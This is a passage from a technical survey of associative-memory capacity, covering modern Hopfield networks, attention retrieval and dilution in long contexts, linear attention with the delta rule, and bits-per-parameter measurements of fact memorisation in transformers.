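The estimate would still be wrong for a modern Hopfield network. If the network had 175 billion weights and each pattern had 32,768 binary entries, enough for one sequence, it could store 5.3 million sequences. Its theoretical limit for this $d$ is vastly higher, but reaching it would take far more weights. The mistake does not affect the main results of Härmä and colleagues, which come from training small transformers and counting the sequences they memorise.

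### Compression by random features

The exponential energy has no exact folded form of a practical size. An exponential contains every power at once, so it would need a weight for every possible group of units, and there are $2^d$ of those. Hoover, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Associative Memory Through the Lens of Random Features*, use an approximation instead. They replace each pattern $x$ with a list $\varphi(x)$ of $Y$ features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of its entries. The features have the property that

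$$\varphi(s) \cdot \varphi(x) \approx e^{-\beta \|s - x\|^2 / 2},$$

where the right-hand side is the similarity between state and pattern in the energy. Adding up the features of all the patterns gives a single vector,

$$T = \sum_{\mu=1}^{M} \varphi(x^{\mu}),$$

and one dot product of $\varphi(s)$ with $T$ then replaces the comparison with every pattern. The network stores only the $Y$ numbers in $T$, since it can regenerate the random combinations from a seed when needed. A new pattern adds its features to $T$ without making it longer. Krotov and colleagues accordingly describe the size of the network as $Y$ instead of $M \times d$.

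In one demonstration, the network stored 20 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Storing these as a list takes $20 \times 12{,}288 = 245{,}760$ numbers, whereas $T$ had 200,000, a saving of just under 20%. The network completed images whose lower 40% was missing, with results close to those of the exact network. Hoover and colleagues expect that more compression is possible if users tolerate larger errors or supply better cues.

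The error shrinks as $\sqrt{d/Y}$, so halving it takes four times as many features. The bound on the error also weakens with more patterns, a larger $\beta$ or a cue farther from the stored patterns. In tests with 500 binary patterns and cues near them, the error in the energy was about 100 times as large with $\beta = 50$ as with $\beta = 10$. When $\beta$ was at least 40 and $d$ at least 100, the gradients could be almost random, and adding as many features as the hardware allowed did not help.

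These failures occur where compression would be most valuable, because a large $\beta$, which keeps patterns apart when there are very many of them, also makes the energy harder to approximate. If the patterns are arbitrary and each number in $T$ has a fixed precision, the information bound also requires $Y$ to grow with the amount of information in the patterns.

### Exponentially many stable states from few weights

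A network can have far more stable states than weights if the states follow a rule. Hillar constructs a classical network with 8,128 units, one for each possible connection between two of 128 points. Its memories are about $10^{37}$ cliques, states in which 64 of the points are all connected to each other and there are no other connections. The network can restore these cliques from damaged copies, and its weights and thresholds take only three distinct values. A network of the same kind and size can hold at most about $2 \times 8{,}128$ random patterns.

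The cliques do not violate the information bound because nobody can choose them individually. The rule "all groups of 64 points" determines every memory, so the network does not have to distinguish this set of memories from any other.

Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026), in *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, apply a related idea to images. They take the two-layer network of Krotov and Hopfield and replace the steep function in the hidden layer with a threshold. Each hidden neuron is then either on or off, and many can be on at once instead of one winning. The $d$ weights of each hidden neuron describe a part of an image, and the state of the feature neurons is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the parts whose hidden neurons are on.

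Almost any combination of parts can be stable if the parts are nearly perpendicular. With suitable scaling, a hidden neuron then receives an input close to 1 if its part is in the combination and close to 0 otherwise, so a threshold of ½ leaves its state unchanged. With $N_h$ hidden neurons there are $2^{N_h}$ combinations, but the network has only $N_h \times d$ weights. For a network with random weights, 50 hidden neurons and 5,000 feature neurons, the paper's bound implies that a given combination is stable with a probability above 99.99%.

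They then trained the weights on the MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images used for training | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Feature neurons | 784 | 3,072 |
| Hidden neurons | 50 | 500 |
| Weights | 39,200 | 1,536,000 |
| Distinct stable states for the images | 57,913 | 49,982 |
| Classifier accuracy on original test images | 99% | 88% |
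| Classifier accuracy on recalled test images | 98% | 56% |

The new network stored far more patterns than it had hidden neurons. With 50 hidden neurons, the softmax version of the earlier network stored 50 digits, and a classifier correctly identified 90% of the digits it recalled. The new network stored all 60,000 training images, and the classifier identified 98% correctly. Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues conclude that the number of memories per weight can grow exponentially with the number of hidden neurons.

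A network can have exponentially many stable states per parameter, but it cannot store exponentially many arbitrary patterns per parameter. Even if every pixel were only black or white, storing 60,000 arbitrary images of 784 pixels would take about 46 million bits, or nearly 1,200 bits for each of the 39,200 weights. The network succeeds because digits share strokes, so 50 parts are enough to approximate them. With two parts $a$ and $b$, for example, its states are $0$, $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. The designer can choose $a$ and $b$ freely, but those choices determine $a + b$.

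The measure of success is also more lenient than in the capacity theorems. A recalled digit counts as correct if a classifier identifies the digit correctly, even if the pixels differ from the original. For CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88% to 56%, which indicates that recall loses much of what distinguishes the classes. With only 16 hidden neurons, there were too few parts for recognisable results.

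The network also has stable states for images it never saw in training. Two new images of the digit 6 led to two different states, each preserving details of its own cue. Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the network generalises to new combinations of familiar parts. But it also means that a stable state near an image doesn't show that the network stored that image. Much of the information in the result can come from the cue, which the network rebuilds from its parts, whereas the information bound applies to a memory that must return only stored patterns.

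Sharma and colleagues show how many weights it takes to attach arbitrary content to a large set of ready-made states. In one of their networks, exactly 3 of 32 label neurons are active at a time, which gives 4,960 stable states. About 2 million trained weights link these states, through 200 hidden neurons, to arbitrary patterns of 4,960 bits each. The network can recall up to 200 such patterns completely. If it uses all 4,960 states, it still recalls some information about every pattern, but at most 0.08 bits for each bit of the original.

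## How many items can attention retrieve from its context?

A standard attention head stores one key for each token in its context, regardless of how many parameters the model has. In one experiment, small transformers retrieved 4,096 associations from a single context with almost no errors. In much longer contexts, the softmax spreads its weight over so many keys that the right one can have little effect on the output. Models that compress the context into a fixed-size matrix save memory, but the matrix can hold only a limited number of associations.

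### The size of the store

While generating text, a transformer saves the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it does not have to compute them again. This store is the KV cache. Its size follows from a model's design, as in the case of Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 0.6 billion parameters. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, used this model for retrieval from contexts of up to about a million tokens. It has 28 layers with 16 query heads each. Every two query heads share one set of keys and values, so a layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each with 128 numbers. One token therefore adds

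$$28 \times 8 \times 2 \times 128 = 57{,}344$$

numbers to the cache.

| Tokens in the context | Patterns per set of keys | Numbers in the KV cache | Compared with the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 57 million | 0.1 times |
| 32,768 | 32,768 | 1.9 billion | 3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 57 billion | 96 times |

The cache becomes larger than the model at about 10,500 tokens. In Hopfield terms, each of the 224 sets of keys is a separate memory with $d = 128$ and one pattern per token. Adding layers or heads creates more memories, but each still holds one pattern per token. Wider feed-forward layers add parameters without changing the cache.

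### How trained matrices separate the keys

The parameters determine whether attention can retrieve the right item. If $W_K$ gives two tokens nearly the same key, a query will typically give them nearly the same attention weight.

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard test of retrieval, multi-query associative recall. The prompt lists random pairs of tokens, each a cue and its partner, and then repeats the cues. The model has to supply the partner of each cue. The pairs change from prompt to prompt, so the model cannot store them in its weights during training. The test requires top-1 retrieval, which means the right token must score higher than every other candidate.

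Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, ran this test with up to 4,096 pairs on two-layer transformers with one head per layer and $d = 64$. Softmax transformers solved it almost perfectly. Their first layer copied each cue into its partner's vector. When the cue appeared again, the second layer searched for the vector that contained it.

The second-layer head put an average of 69% to 93% of its weight on the right token, depending on the training run. With random keys and standard scaling, that token would get an estimated weight of only about 13% to 18%, because the context contains 8,000 to 12,000 tokens. Training had therefore made the right key stand out much more than it would among random keys. But the models learned this only when the number of pairs increased gradually. Softmax transformers trained directly on four pairs did not find the solution in 100,000 steps, so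 a low score on this test may reflect poor training rather than a lack of capacity.

Brösamle also replaced the softmax with an exact lookup. The head rounds every entry of its queries and keys to +1 or −1, then returns the value of the latest key that matches the query in all 64 entries. If no key matches, it returns zeros. A head can distinguish $2^{64}$ keys (about 18 quintillion). After training on prompts with only eight pairs, these models recalled between 99.58% and 99.73% of 4,096 pairs. Their second layer used between 4,099 and 4,107 different keys for the 4,096 cues, so almost every cue had its own key.

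Exact lookup worked less well for ordinary text. Language models of this kind, with up to 834 million parameters, performed only as well as softmax transformers a little more than half their size, and they were worse than softmax models at recall over long distances. After 16,000 tokens, each head in the largest model held an average of 1,700 different keys, so most tokens had overwritten an earlier token with the same key. A softmax head overwrites nothing, but it too may distinguish far fewer items than there are tokens.

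More parameters do not make up for an unsuitable design. Arora and colleagues compared attention with Hyena, an architecture that mixes tokens using filters fixed by training instead of comparing queries with keys. When a rare word pair had already occurred in the text, an attention model with 70 million parameters predicted the second word better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. They also proved that Hyena and similar designs need more width for the recall task as the context gets longer, while attention does not.

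Attention can also work on very large stores if it only has to pick out a small relevant group. *Modern Hopfield Networks and Attention for Immune Repertoire Classification* applied it to hundreds of thousands of immune receptor sequences per person, of which as few as 0.01% indicated the person's immune status. The method classified people more accurately than competing methods. This is easier than associative recall because the model does not have to return any individual sequence, although the relevant sequences together still need enough weight.

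### Linear attention

Linear attention removes the softmax, so each value counts in proportion to the dot product of its key with the query. The head can then add up the keys and values before any query arrives:

$$\sum_{j} (k_j \cdot q)\, v_j = A q, \qquad A = \sum_{j} v_j k_j^{\top}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $A$ is a sum of products of one value entry and one key entry. This is the Hebb rule of the classical Hopfield network, except that it links a key to a separate value instead of a pattern to itself. $A$ always has $d^2$ entries, as many as a KV cache holds for $d/2$ tokens. With $d = 128$, linear attention therefore uses less memory than standard attention from the 65th token on.

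Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, derive the price of this saving. If the keys have length 1 and the query equals key $i$, the output is

$$A k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j.$$

The interference in the second term is zero for every choice of values only if the keys are perpendicular to each other, and a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions.

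With a better way of writing to the matrix, the keys need only be linearly independent (no key is a weighted sum of the others) rather than perpendicular. Each number the matrix must return gives one linear equation in its entries. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) shows for a related memory that $d^2$ entries can store $d^2$ single numbers exactly. Each value consists of $d$ numbers, so the matrix can store $d$ arbitrary associations. Any further key is a weighted sum of the first $d$, so the values already stored determine what the matrix returns for it.

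Schlag and colleagues proposed the delta rule to make better use of this room. Before writing a new pair, the head reads what the matrix currently returns for the key and writes only the difference:

$$A \leftarrow A + \eta\,(v - A k)\, k^{\top}.$$

The model computes the write strength $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token.

For example, suppose $d = 2$ and the values are single numbers. Key 1 is (1, 0) with value 10, and key 2 is (0.6, 0.8) with value 20. The keys are linearly independent but have a dot product of 0.6.

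| Way of writing | Result for key 1 (correct: 10) | Result for key 2 (correct: 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 22 | 26 |
| Delta rule with η = 1, one pass | 18.4 | 20 |
| Delta rule with η = 1, many passes | 10 | 20 |
| Correction in a direction key 1 does not use | 10 | 20 |

After one pass, the delta rule returns the newest value exactly, but storing it has introduced an error into the older one. Repeating both pairs would remove the error, but each pair normally appears only once in a context. The method in the last row avoids the error by correcting along (0, 1), which is perpendicular to key 1.

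*Variational Linear Attention* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) builds on this last idea. A second $d \times d$ matrix records the directions that earlier writes used and steers new corrections away from them. Pandey and Singh show that the underlying least-squares method recovers up to $d$ linearly independent associations, and they note that their design does not raise this limit. The design also rescales each correction for stability, which makes recovery approximate.

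In tests with $d = 32$, the new rule recalled all 24 pairs, while DeltaNet, a model based on the delta rule, recalled 1%. With 32 pairs, the new rule's accuracy fell to 62%, and in a shorter training run with 48 pairs it was 4%. The comparison with DeltaNet is weak evidence because the baselines were probably undertrained. A softmax transformer in the same experiments got only 26% right with four pairs, although softmax transformers can learn thousands of pairs with suitable training.

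Other successors control which old information stays in the matrix. Gated DeltaNet shrinks the whole matrix by a variable factor before each correction, and Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate factor for each entry of the key, as *KDA+* (2026) explains. Neither method adds entries to the matrix. *Direct access attention* (2026) describes the gain from the delta rule as "interference removed rather than slots added". *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) concludes that only a larger state can lift the limit.

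### Recall as the number of pairs grows

In practice, a fixed matrix can answer more than $d$ queries correctly because top-1 retrieval can succeed despite some interference. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured this capacity in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* by training small models on multi-query associative recall with 4,096 possible partners and varying the state size, the total number of entries in a layer's matrices. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet both recalled about one pair for every 32 entries. At that rate, a single matrix with $d = 64$ would recall about 128 pairs, twice its limit for exact values. Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs in the prompt increased.

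They then kept the state size fixed and varied the total parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million. Recall hardly changed, except in some narrow models and models with unusual head shapes. This is direct evidence that the size of the state limits recall from context, and that adding parameters without enlarging the state helps little.

Each pair took about 36 entries when there were 16,384 possible partners, compared with 32 when there were 4,096. Identifying one of 16,384 tokens takes 14 bits and one of 4,096 takes 12, so the models stored about 0.38 bits per entry in both cases. The limit therefore seems to be on the amount of information rather than the number of pairs.

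Lindqvist and Orvieto used the ratio to predict that one layer with the state size of their language models, about 130,000 entries, could recall roughly 3,600 pairs. They tested this prediction with 4,096 pairs in a 16,000-token context.

| Model | Size of the store | Pairs recalled out of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, one layer | About 130,000 numbers | 3,018 |
| DeltaNet, one layer | About 130,000 numbers | 3,442 |
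| Softmax transformer, two layers | 512 numbers per pair | Nearly all |
| Exact-match transformer, two layers | Grows with the number of different keys | About 4,080 |

The last two rows come from Brösamle's experiments, which used fewer possible partners, so the comparison is rough, but it does show that the fixed matrices store pairs more compactly. The softmax transformer uses about 2 million numbers for the 4,096 pairs, but it can keep adding more. In the same experiments, a Gated DeltaNet with a matrix of 64 by 128 entries per layer failed at large numbers of pairs. At one pair per 32 entries, each of its layers would hold only about 256 pairs.

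Recall depends on a model's architecture as well as the size of its state. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) found that a larger state improved recall within every architecture it tested, but some architectures recalled much less than others with the same state size. It also proved a lower bound on the state size that any recurrent model, one that carries a fixed-size summary from token to token, needs for exact recall. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) tested a model that spreads its contents over many separate slots. With 200 pairs and the most distinct keys, the model answered 30% of queries correctly, compared with 95% for full attention.

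Language models may also leave much of their capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models with about 340 million parameters on ordinary text and then had them copy a passage, supplying the correct preceding tokens at each step. With 2,048 tokens to copy, the softmax model predicted 95.4% of tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did about as well as it did without seeing the passage. After further training on copying, it reached 99.8% accuracy at this length with the same state size, but became much worse at predicting unseen text.

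After the same extra training, the softmax model copied passages of up to 4,096 tokens perfectly, but its accuracy dropped to 3% at 8,192 tokens. Its cache still contained every token of the passage, so the model had stored the tokens but failed to retrieve them.

### Dilution in long contexts

Even if a head gives the right key the highest score, a long context can leave that key with little weight. Suppose the right key scores 8 higher than each of $n$ other keys, which all have the same score. Its softmax weight is

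$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + n}.$$

If one key's score is 8 higher than every other key's, softmax attention gives it 75% of the weight when there are 1,000 other keys, 23% when there are 10,000 and 0.3% when there are a million. To keep the weight at 75% with a million other keys, the gap in scores would have to grow from 8 to about 15. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the gap has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the context length. With sparsemax, which can give keys a weight of exactly zero, a gap of 1 is enough to give a single key all the weight at any length.

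Gollapudi and colleagues measured this effect in a realistic task. They trained Qwen3-0.6B to read a collection of documents and a question, then output the code of the document that answers the question. They trained it with 256 documents at a time and tested it with 500 to 10,000. In layer 19, where the model begins to select its answer, they compared the size of the correct document's contribution with that of the layer's whole attention output. They also trained the same base model as a conventional search system, which represents each document by a single vector.

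| Documents in the context | Right document's contribution, relative to the whole output | Questions answered with the right document | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The size of the layer's whole output fell by only about a third, so content from irrelevant documents had largely replaced content from the right one. Larger models have the same problem. Google's Gemini-3-flash, with no special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test.

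Dilution explains only part of the decline. The conventional search system, which has no softmax over the context, also lost most of its accuracy, because larger collections contained more documents that resembled the right one. The scores inside the model became less reliable too. At least one head in layer 19 ranked the right document first for 98% of questions with 500 documents, 33% with 5,000, and 8% with 10,000.

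The clearest evidence for dilution comes from removing the competing keys. Gollapudi and colleagues used the model's attention scores in layer 16 to select 256 documents and hid the rest from the later layers. With 10,000 documents, this raised accuracy from 0.2% to 18.8%, close to that of conventional search. Restricting attention to $k$ keys also limits how widely the weight can spread. *DashAttention* (2026) measures this spread by entropy, which is at most $\log k$ for $k$ keys but grows like $\log n$ for softmax attention over $n$ tokens.

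Another remedy multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, which in effect raises $\beta$ as documents are added. It recovered much of the lost accuracy, but with 10,000 documents the right one still received only 1.9% of the attention weight in layer 19, up from 0.18%.

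## How many associations can trained weights hold?

The number of associations that trained weights can hold grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. An association pairs an input with the output it should produce, such as a country with its capital. When the context does not contain the output, it has to come from the weights. In most measurements, well-trained small language models hold between 2 and 4 bits per parameter.

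### One matrix as a memory

The simplest store of this kind is a single matrix $W$ with $d^2$ trained entries. Every input has a key vector $v_i$ and every output has a vector $u_i$, each with $d$ numbers and a length close to 1. The matrix is a sum of outer products, one for each association:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{M} u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Linear attention builds the same sum from the context, but here the matrix entries are parameters. In both cases, multiplying the matrix by key $i$ gives the right output plus interference, which is the sum of all the other outputs, each weighted by the dot product of its key with key $i$. The memory then returns the vector from a fixed list of outputs that has the largest dot product with this result.

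Choosing the right output from a list is much easier than reproducing a pattern. Suppose $d = 4{,}096$ and the matrix holds 628,000 associations between random vectors. Two random keys typically have a dot product of about ±1/64, so the interference is a sum of 628,000 vectors of roughly this length in random directions. The sum has a length of about 12.4, while the right output has a length of 1. A Hopfield network would fail with this much noise, because it has to get the signs of nearly all 4,096 entries right, and the noise in a single entry is typically 12 times as large as the signal. The dot product with an output vector combines the signal from all the entries. In the direction of any one wrong output, the interference is only about 12.4/64 = 0.19, compared with 1 for the right output.

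Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, point out that choosing the output from a fixed list raises the capacity from about $d$ to about $d^2$. Their result requires each input to have a different output. If many inputs share an output, the capacity of a linear memory can fall to about $d$.

The gain is larger in the number of items than in information. A classical Hopfield network with 4,096 units holds about 570 patterns of 4,096 bits each, or 2.3 million bits. The matrix holds 628,000 associations, but picking one output from a list of that length takes only 19.3 bits, so the total is about 12 million bits. With the best possible weights, a Hopfield network of this size could hold 8,192 patterns, or 34 million bits.

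### The threshold for top-1 retrieval

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, calculated how many associations the best possible matrix can hold. They require top-1 retrieval for every key. For random Gaussian vectors and large $d$, they prove that a suitable matrix almost certainly exists if

$$d^2 > 2M \ln M,$$

and almost certainly does not exist if $d^2$ is smaller than this by any fixed percentage. A rough calculation for the sum of outer products gives the same threshold.

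- The right output has a score of about 1.
- The score of a wrong output $j$ is a sum of about $M$ products $(u_j \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot v_i)$. Each dot product is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so each product is about $1/d$. With random signs, $M$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{M}/d$.
- The largest of $M$ independent Gaussian values is about $\sqrt{2 \ln M}$ times their typical size. The strongest wrong output therefore scores about $\sqrt{2M \ln M}/d$.
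- The right output wins if this score is below 1, which means $d^2 > 2M \ln M$.

For $d = 4{,}096$, the matrix has 16.8 million entries, and the threshold allows about 628,000 associations. At 19.3 bits each, this is about 0.72 bits per parameter. The rate is the same for any $d$, because the threshold fixes $M \log_2 M / d^2$ at $1/(2 \ln 2)$. (The exact information content is slightly lower, about 0.67 bits per parameter for this $d$, because no two keys share an output.)

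The rough calculation applies to a typical key. The plain sum of outer products retrieves most associations up to this threshold, but the scores of the right outputs also vary, and some fall too low. Barnfield and colleagues find that the plain sum retrieves every association only if $d^2$ exceeds $8M \ln M$. With $d = 4{,}096$, that allows about 174,000 associations.

The proof that a better matrix exists reserves some coordinates, uses the rest for a plain sum, and then corrects the failures with the reserved ones. The reserved share shrinks so slowly with $M$ that it would still be 72% for 628,000 associations, so the construction works as a proof but is not a practical design. The proof of the other direction expresses the task as inequalities, one for each pair of a key and a wrong output. Below the threshold, some positive combination of these inequalities reduces to $0 > 0$, so no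 matrix can satisfy them all.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same threshold with methods from statistical physics. They studied a simplified problem in which each key has its own independent list of wrong outputs. They also explained how the best matrix outperforms the plain sum. Under the plain sum, the scores of the right outputs vary widely, so some are higher than necessary and others are too low. The best matrix brings the right scores to just above the highest wrong scores.

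They also analysed a product of two narrower matrices, which corresponds to a network with two linear layers. If the inner layer has a quarter of the full width, the two matrices together have half as many entries as $W$, but their predicted capacity is about 62% of $W$'s.

In simulations by both groups, finite memories stored more associations than the threshold predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a corrected condition of about $d^2 > M(2 \ln M - 3 \ln \ln M)$. For $d = 4{,}096$, this would raise the limit from 628,000 to about 860,000 associations, or 1.0 bits per parameter.

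### Accepting a high rank instead of first place

The threshold includes a logarithm because the right output must score higher than every other output, every time. A layer in the middle of a model may not need to meet this requirement, since later layers can select from the highest-scoring outputs. Barnfield and colleagues therefore also study a criterion in which the right output must score higher than the average of its strongest competitors, for instance the top 1%. With that cutoff, an output that meets the criterion is always in the top 1% itself.

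Without the logarithm, the number of associations can grow in direct proportion to $d^2$. If $r$ is the fraction of competitors in the average, the limit is

$$\frac{M}{d^2} = \frac{1}{(1+c^2)\,\Phi(c) + c\,\varphi(c)},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of a standard Gaussian variable, and $c$ is the average of its highest fraction $r$ of values. For $r = 1\%$, $c$ is about 2.67 and the limit is $0.12d^2$. Up to this limit, the matrix can meet the criterion for all but a vanishing share of the keys.

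| Criterion | Matrix | Associations for d = 4,096 | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right output first for every key | Plain sum | 174,000 | 0.18 |
| Right output first for every key | Best possible | 628,000 | 0.72 |
| Right output above the average of the top 1% | Best possible | 2.1 million | 0.82 |
| Right output above the average of the top 10% | Best possible | 4.1 million | 0.82 |

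In the last two rows, each association counts as only 6.6 or 3.3 bits, the information needed to narrow the list to 1% or 10% of its length. This weaker criterion allows several times as many associations, mainly because each one requires less information.

### Facts in a one-layer transformer

The thresholds for a single matrix are based only on the number of entries in $W$. The key and output vectors for 628,000 associations take another 5.1 billion numbers, about 300 times as many as $W$ has. Nichani and colleagues treat these vectors as fixed and shared by the whole model, so they cannot be tuned for one memory's task. Random vectors contain no information about which key belongs with which output, so the matrix has to store all of it.

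Under this assumption, they prove that several kinds of memory can store a number of associations proportional to their parameter count, apart from logarithmic factors. The number grows as $d^2$ for a single matrix and as $m \times d$ for a feed-forward layer with $m$ hidden units, which has $2md$ parameters. In their feed-forward construction, the hidden units approximate a power of the dot product between the query and each stored key. As in the modern Hopfield networks of Krotov and Hopfield, a higher power reduces interference, but the number of weights still limits the number of associations. In experiments that required at least 99% accuracy, both the single matrix and the feed-forward layer followed the predicted growth.

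Nichani and colleagues then built a test closer to language. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens. The model has to find both and give the answer, which the prompt does not contain. They prove that a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer can store the facts in the weights of either layer.

- In the feed-forward version, attention picks out the subject and the relation and adds their vectors. The feed-forward layer then maps each sum to an answer.
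- In the attention-only version, the value and output matrices of the heads map "France" to a mixture of all the answers about France, and "capital" to a mixture of all the capitals. Paris is in both mixtures, so it gets the highest score.

Across trained models with different numbers of parameters in attention and in the feed-forward layer, the largest number of facts a model could learn grew linearly with its total number of parameters. For a fixed set of 32 subjects and 32 relations, feed-forward parameters could replace attention parameters and vice versa, as long as attention kept enough parameters to find the relevant tokens.

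Their lower bound comes from applying the general information bound to this task. Each of the 1,024 facts in the fixed set has one of eight possible answers, so a model that makes no errors must store at least $1{,}024 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ bits. It must also store which eight answers belong to each relation.

### Why fewer parameters can still mean as many bits

Some theorems seem to allow far more efficient storage. A theorem in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) implies that a transformer can memorise $M$ input sequences, each with one label, using about $\sqrt{M}$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. A million facts would need on the order of a thousand parameters.

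This type of construction needs fewer parameters because each one is more precise. The paper also tracks bit complexity, the number of bits needed to write down a parameter. Multiplying it by the number of parameters gives the model's size in bits. Nichani and colleagues note that such constructions need about $\sqrt{M}$ bits per parameter. A million facts therefore take about a thousand parameters of about a thousand bits each, or a million bits in total. At the usual 16 or 32 bits per parameter, the same information takes many more parameters.

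Nichani and colleagues also point out that these constructions cannot be learned at ordinary precision. Their own memories are easier to obtain because one step of gradient descent on a suitable loss produces the sum of outer products. A version with coarsely rounded weights also works.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues described the feed-forward layers of transformers as key-value memories. Each hidden unit has $d$ incoming weights, which act as a key, and $d$ outgoing weights, which act as a value, where $d$ is the size of the full token vector. The layer sums the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the token's vector. This resembles attention, but the keys and values are parameters, and no softmax normalizes the match scores.

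In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each feed-forward layer has 2,048 key-value pairs, one for each hidden unit. If each pair held one fact, the layer would hold 2,048 facts in 2.1 million parameters. The results of Nichani and colleagues imply that the number of facts can instead grow with the number of parameters, because many facts can share the same hidden units.

Experiments suggest that feed-forward layers store associations efficiently, but that attention layers can store them too. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) added LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights, to a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters and trained them to memorise random tokens. An adapter with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter on the feed-forward layers and 2.03 on the attention layers. In a larger pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B,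 the feed-forward adapter stored more than four times as much as the attention adapter, although training there was much shorter.

A feed-forward adapter directly changes the vector the model uses to predict the next token, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier tokens. Tan and colleagues suggest this is one reason for the difference.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed the feed-forward layers from transformers and trained the attention-only models from scratch. These models stored about as many bits per parameter as complete transformers after 1,000 presentations of each fact, but less than two-thirds as many after 100. Attention weights can therefore hold facts too, but they seem to learn them more slowly.

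### Two bits or three and a half

The attention-only models were part of a larger study in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on biographies of invented people. Each person has a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. The attributes other than the name contain about 47.6 bits per person. The wording varies between presentations, but the facts stay the same. Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's loss on the names and attributes to calculate how many bits it had learned.

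They tested models with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. After 1,000 presentations of each fact, peak capacity was at least 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth and width, and no model exceeded 2.3. Near-perfect recall required slightly more parameters. A set of 10 million people contains about 516 million bits, including the names, so a model needs about 287 million parameters by their rule of 1.8 bits per parameter. After further training, the models could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had learned more than the wording of the biographies.

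Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, which gives 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. If a trained model can encode one of these sequences in 100 bits, it has memorised the other 604. For each model, Morris and colleagues increased the number of sequences until the total memorised stopped growing, and took that maximum as the model's capacity.

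Morris and colleagues found that models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters stored roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. They regard these figures as lower bounds because training may not find the best possible weights.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) confirms that larger models can memorise more when trained on random binary sequences. They also learn faster, and large models can memorise a sequence after seeing it once.

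### Exponential in width, linear in parameters

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, report that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width. Their facts are random combinations of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, capital of, France. For each set of facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn all of it without error. The necessary width was about

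$$d = 2.756 \ln(M + 80.6) - 10.09$$

for sets of 45 to 49,920 facts. For large sets, two additional dimensions are enough to double the number of facts.

This looks like the exponential capacity of a modern Hopfield network, but again the number of parameters grows with the number of facts. Every person or place in the data has its own token, with a trained vector in the model's embedding table, so more facts require a larger table. For the largest set, which has 16,640 entities and three relations, the model needs a width of 19.

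| Part of the model | Parameters | Bits of facts per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward layers alone | 4,617 | 152 |
| Embedding table | 316,217 | – |
| Whole model | 320,834 | 2.2 |

The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits. The attention and feed-forward layers cannot hold all of this, since each of their parameters would have to store 152 bits. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which has 99% of the parameters. Basareh and colleagues calculate that the whole model stores between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets, with signs that the rate levels off.

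They also varied the size of the table while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. With 9,216 entities and one relation, the model needed a width of only 6. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table had far fewer rows, and the model needed a width of 45. Calculated from each model's parameter count, the rate fell only from about 2.2 to 1.8 bits per parameter, even though the width grew more than sevenfold.

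The necessary width depended heavily on training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, it grew roughly as $M^{0.75}$ instead of logarithmically. Their full procedure tuned more settings and presented every fact up to 40,000 times. A model that fails to memorise a set of facts may therefore have enough parameters but inadequate training.

### Why the measurements differ

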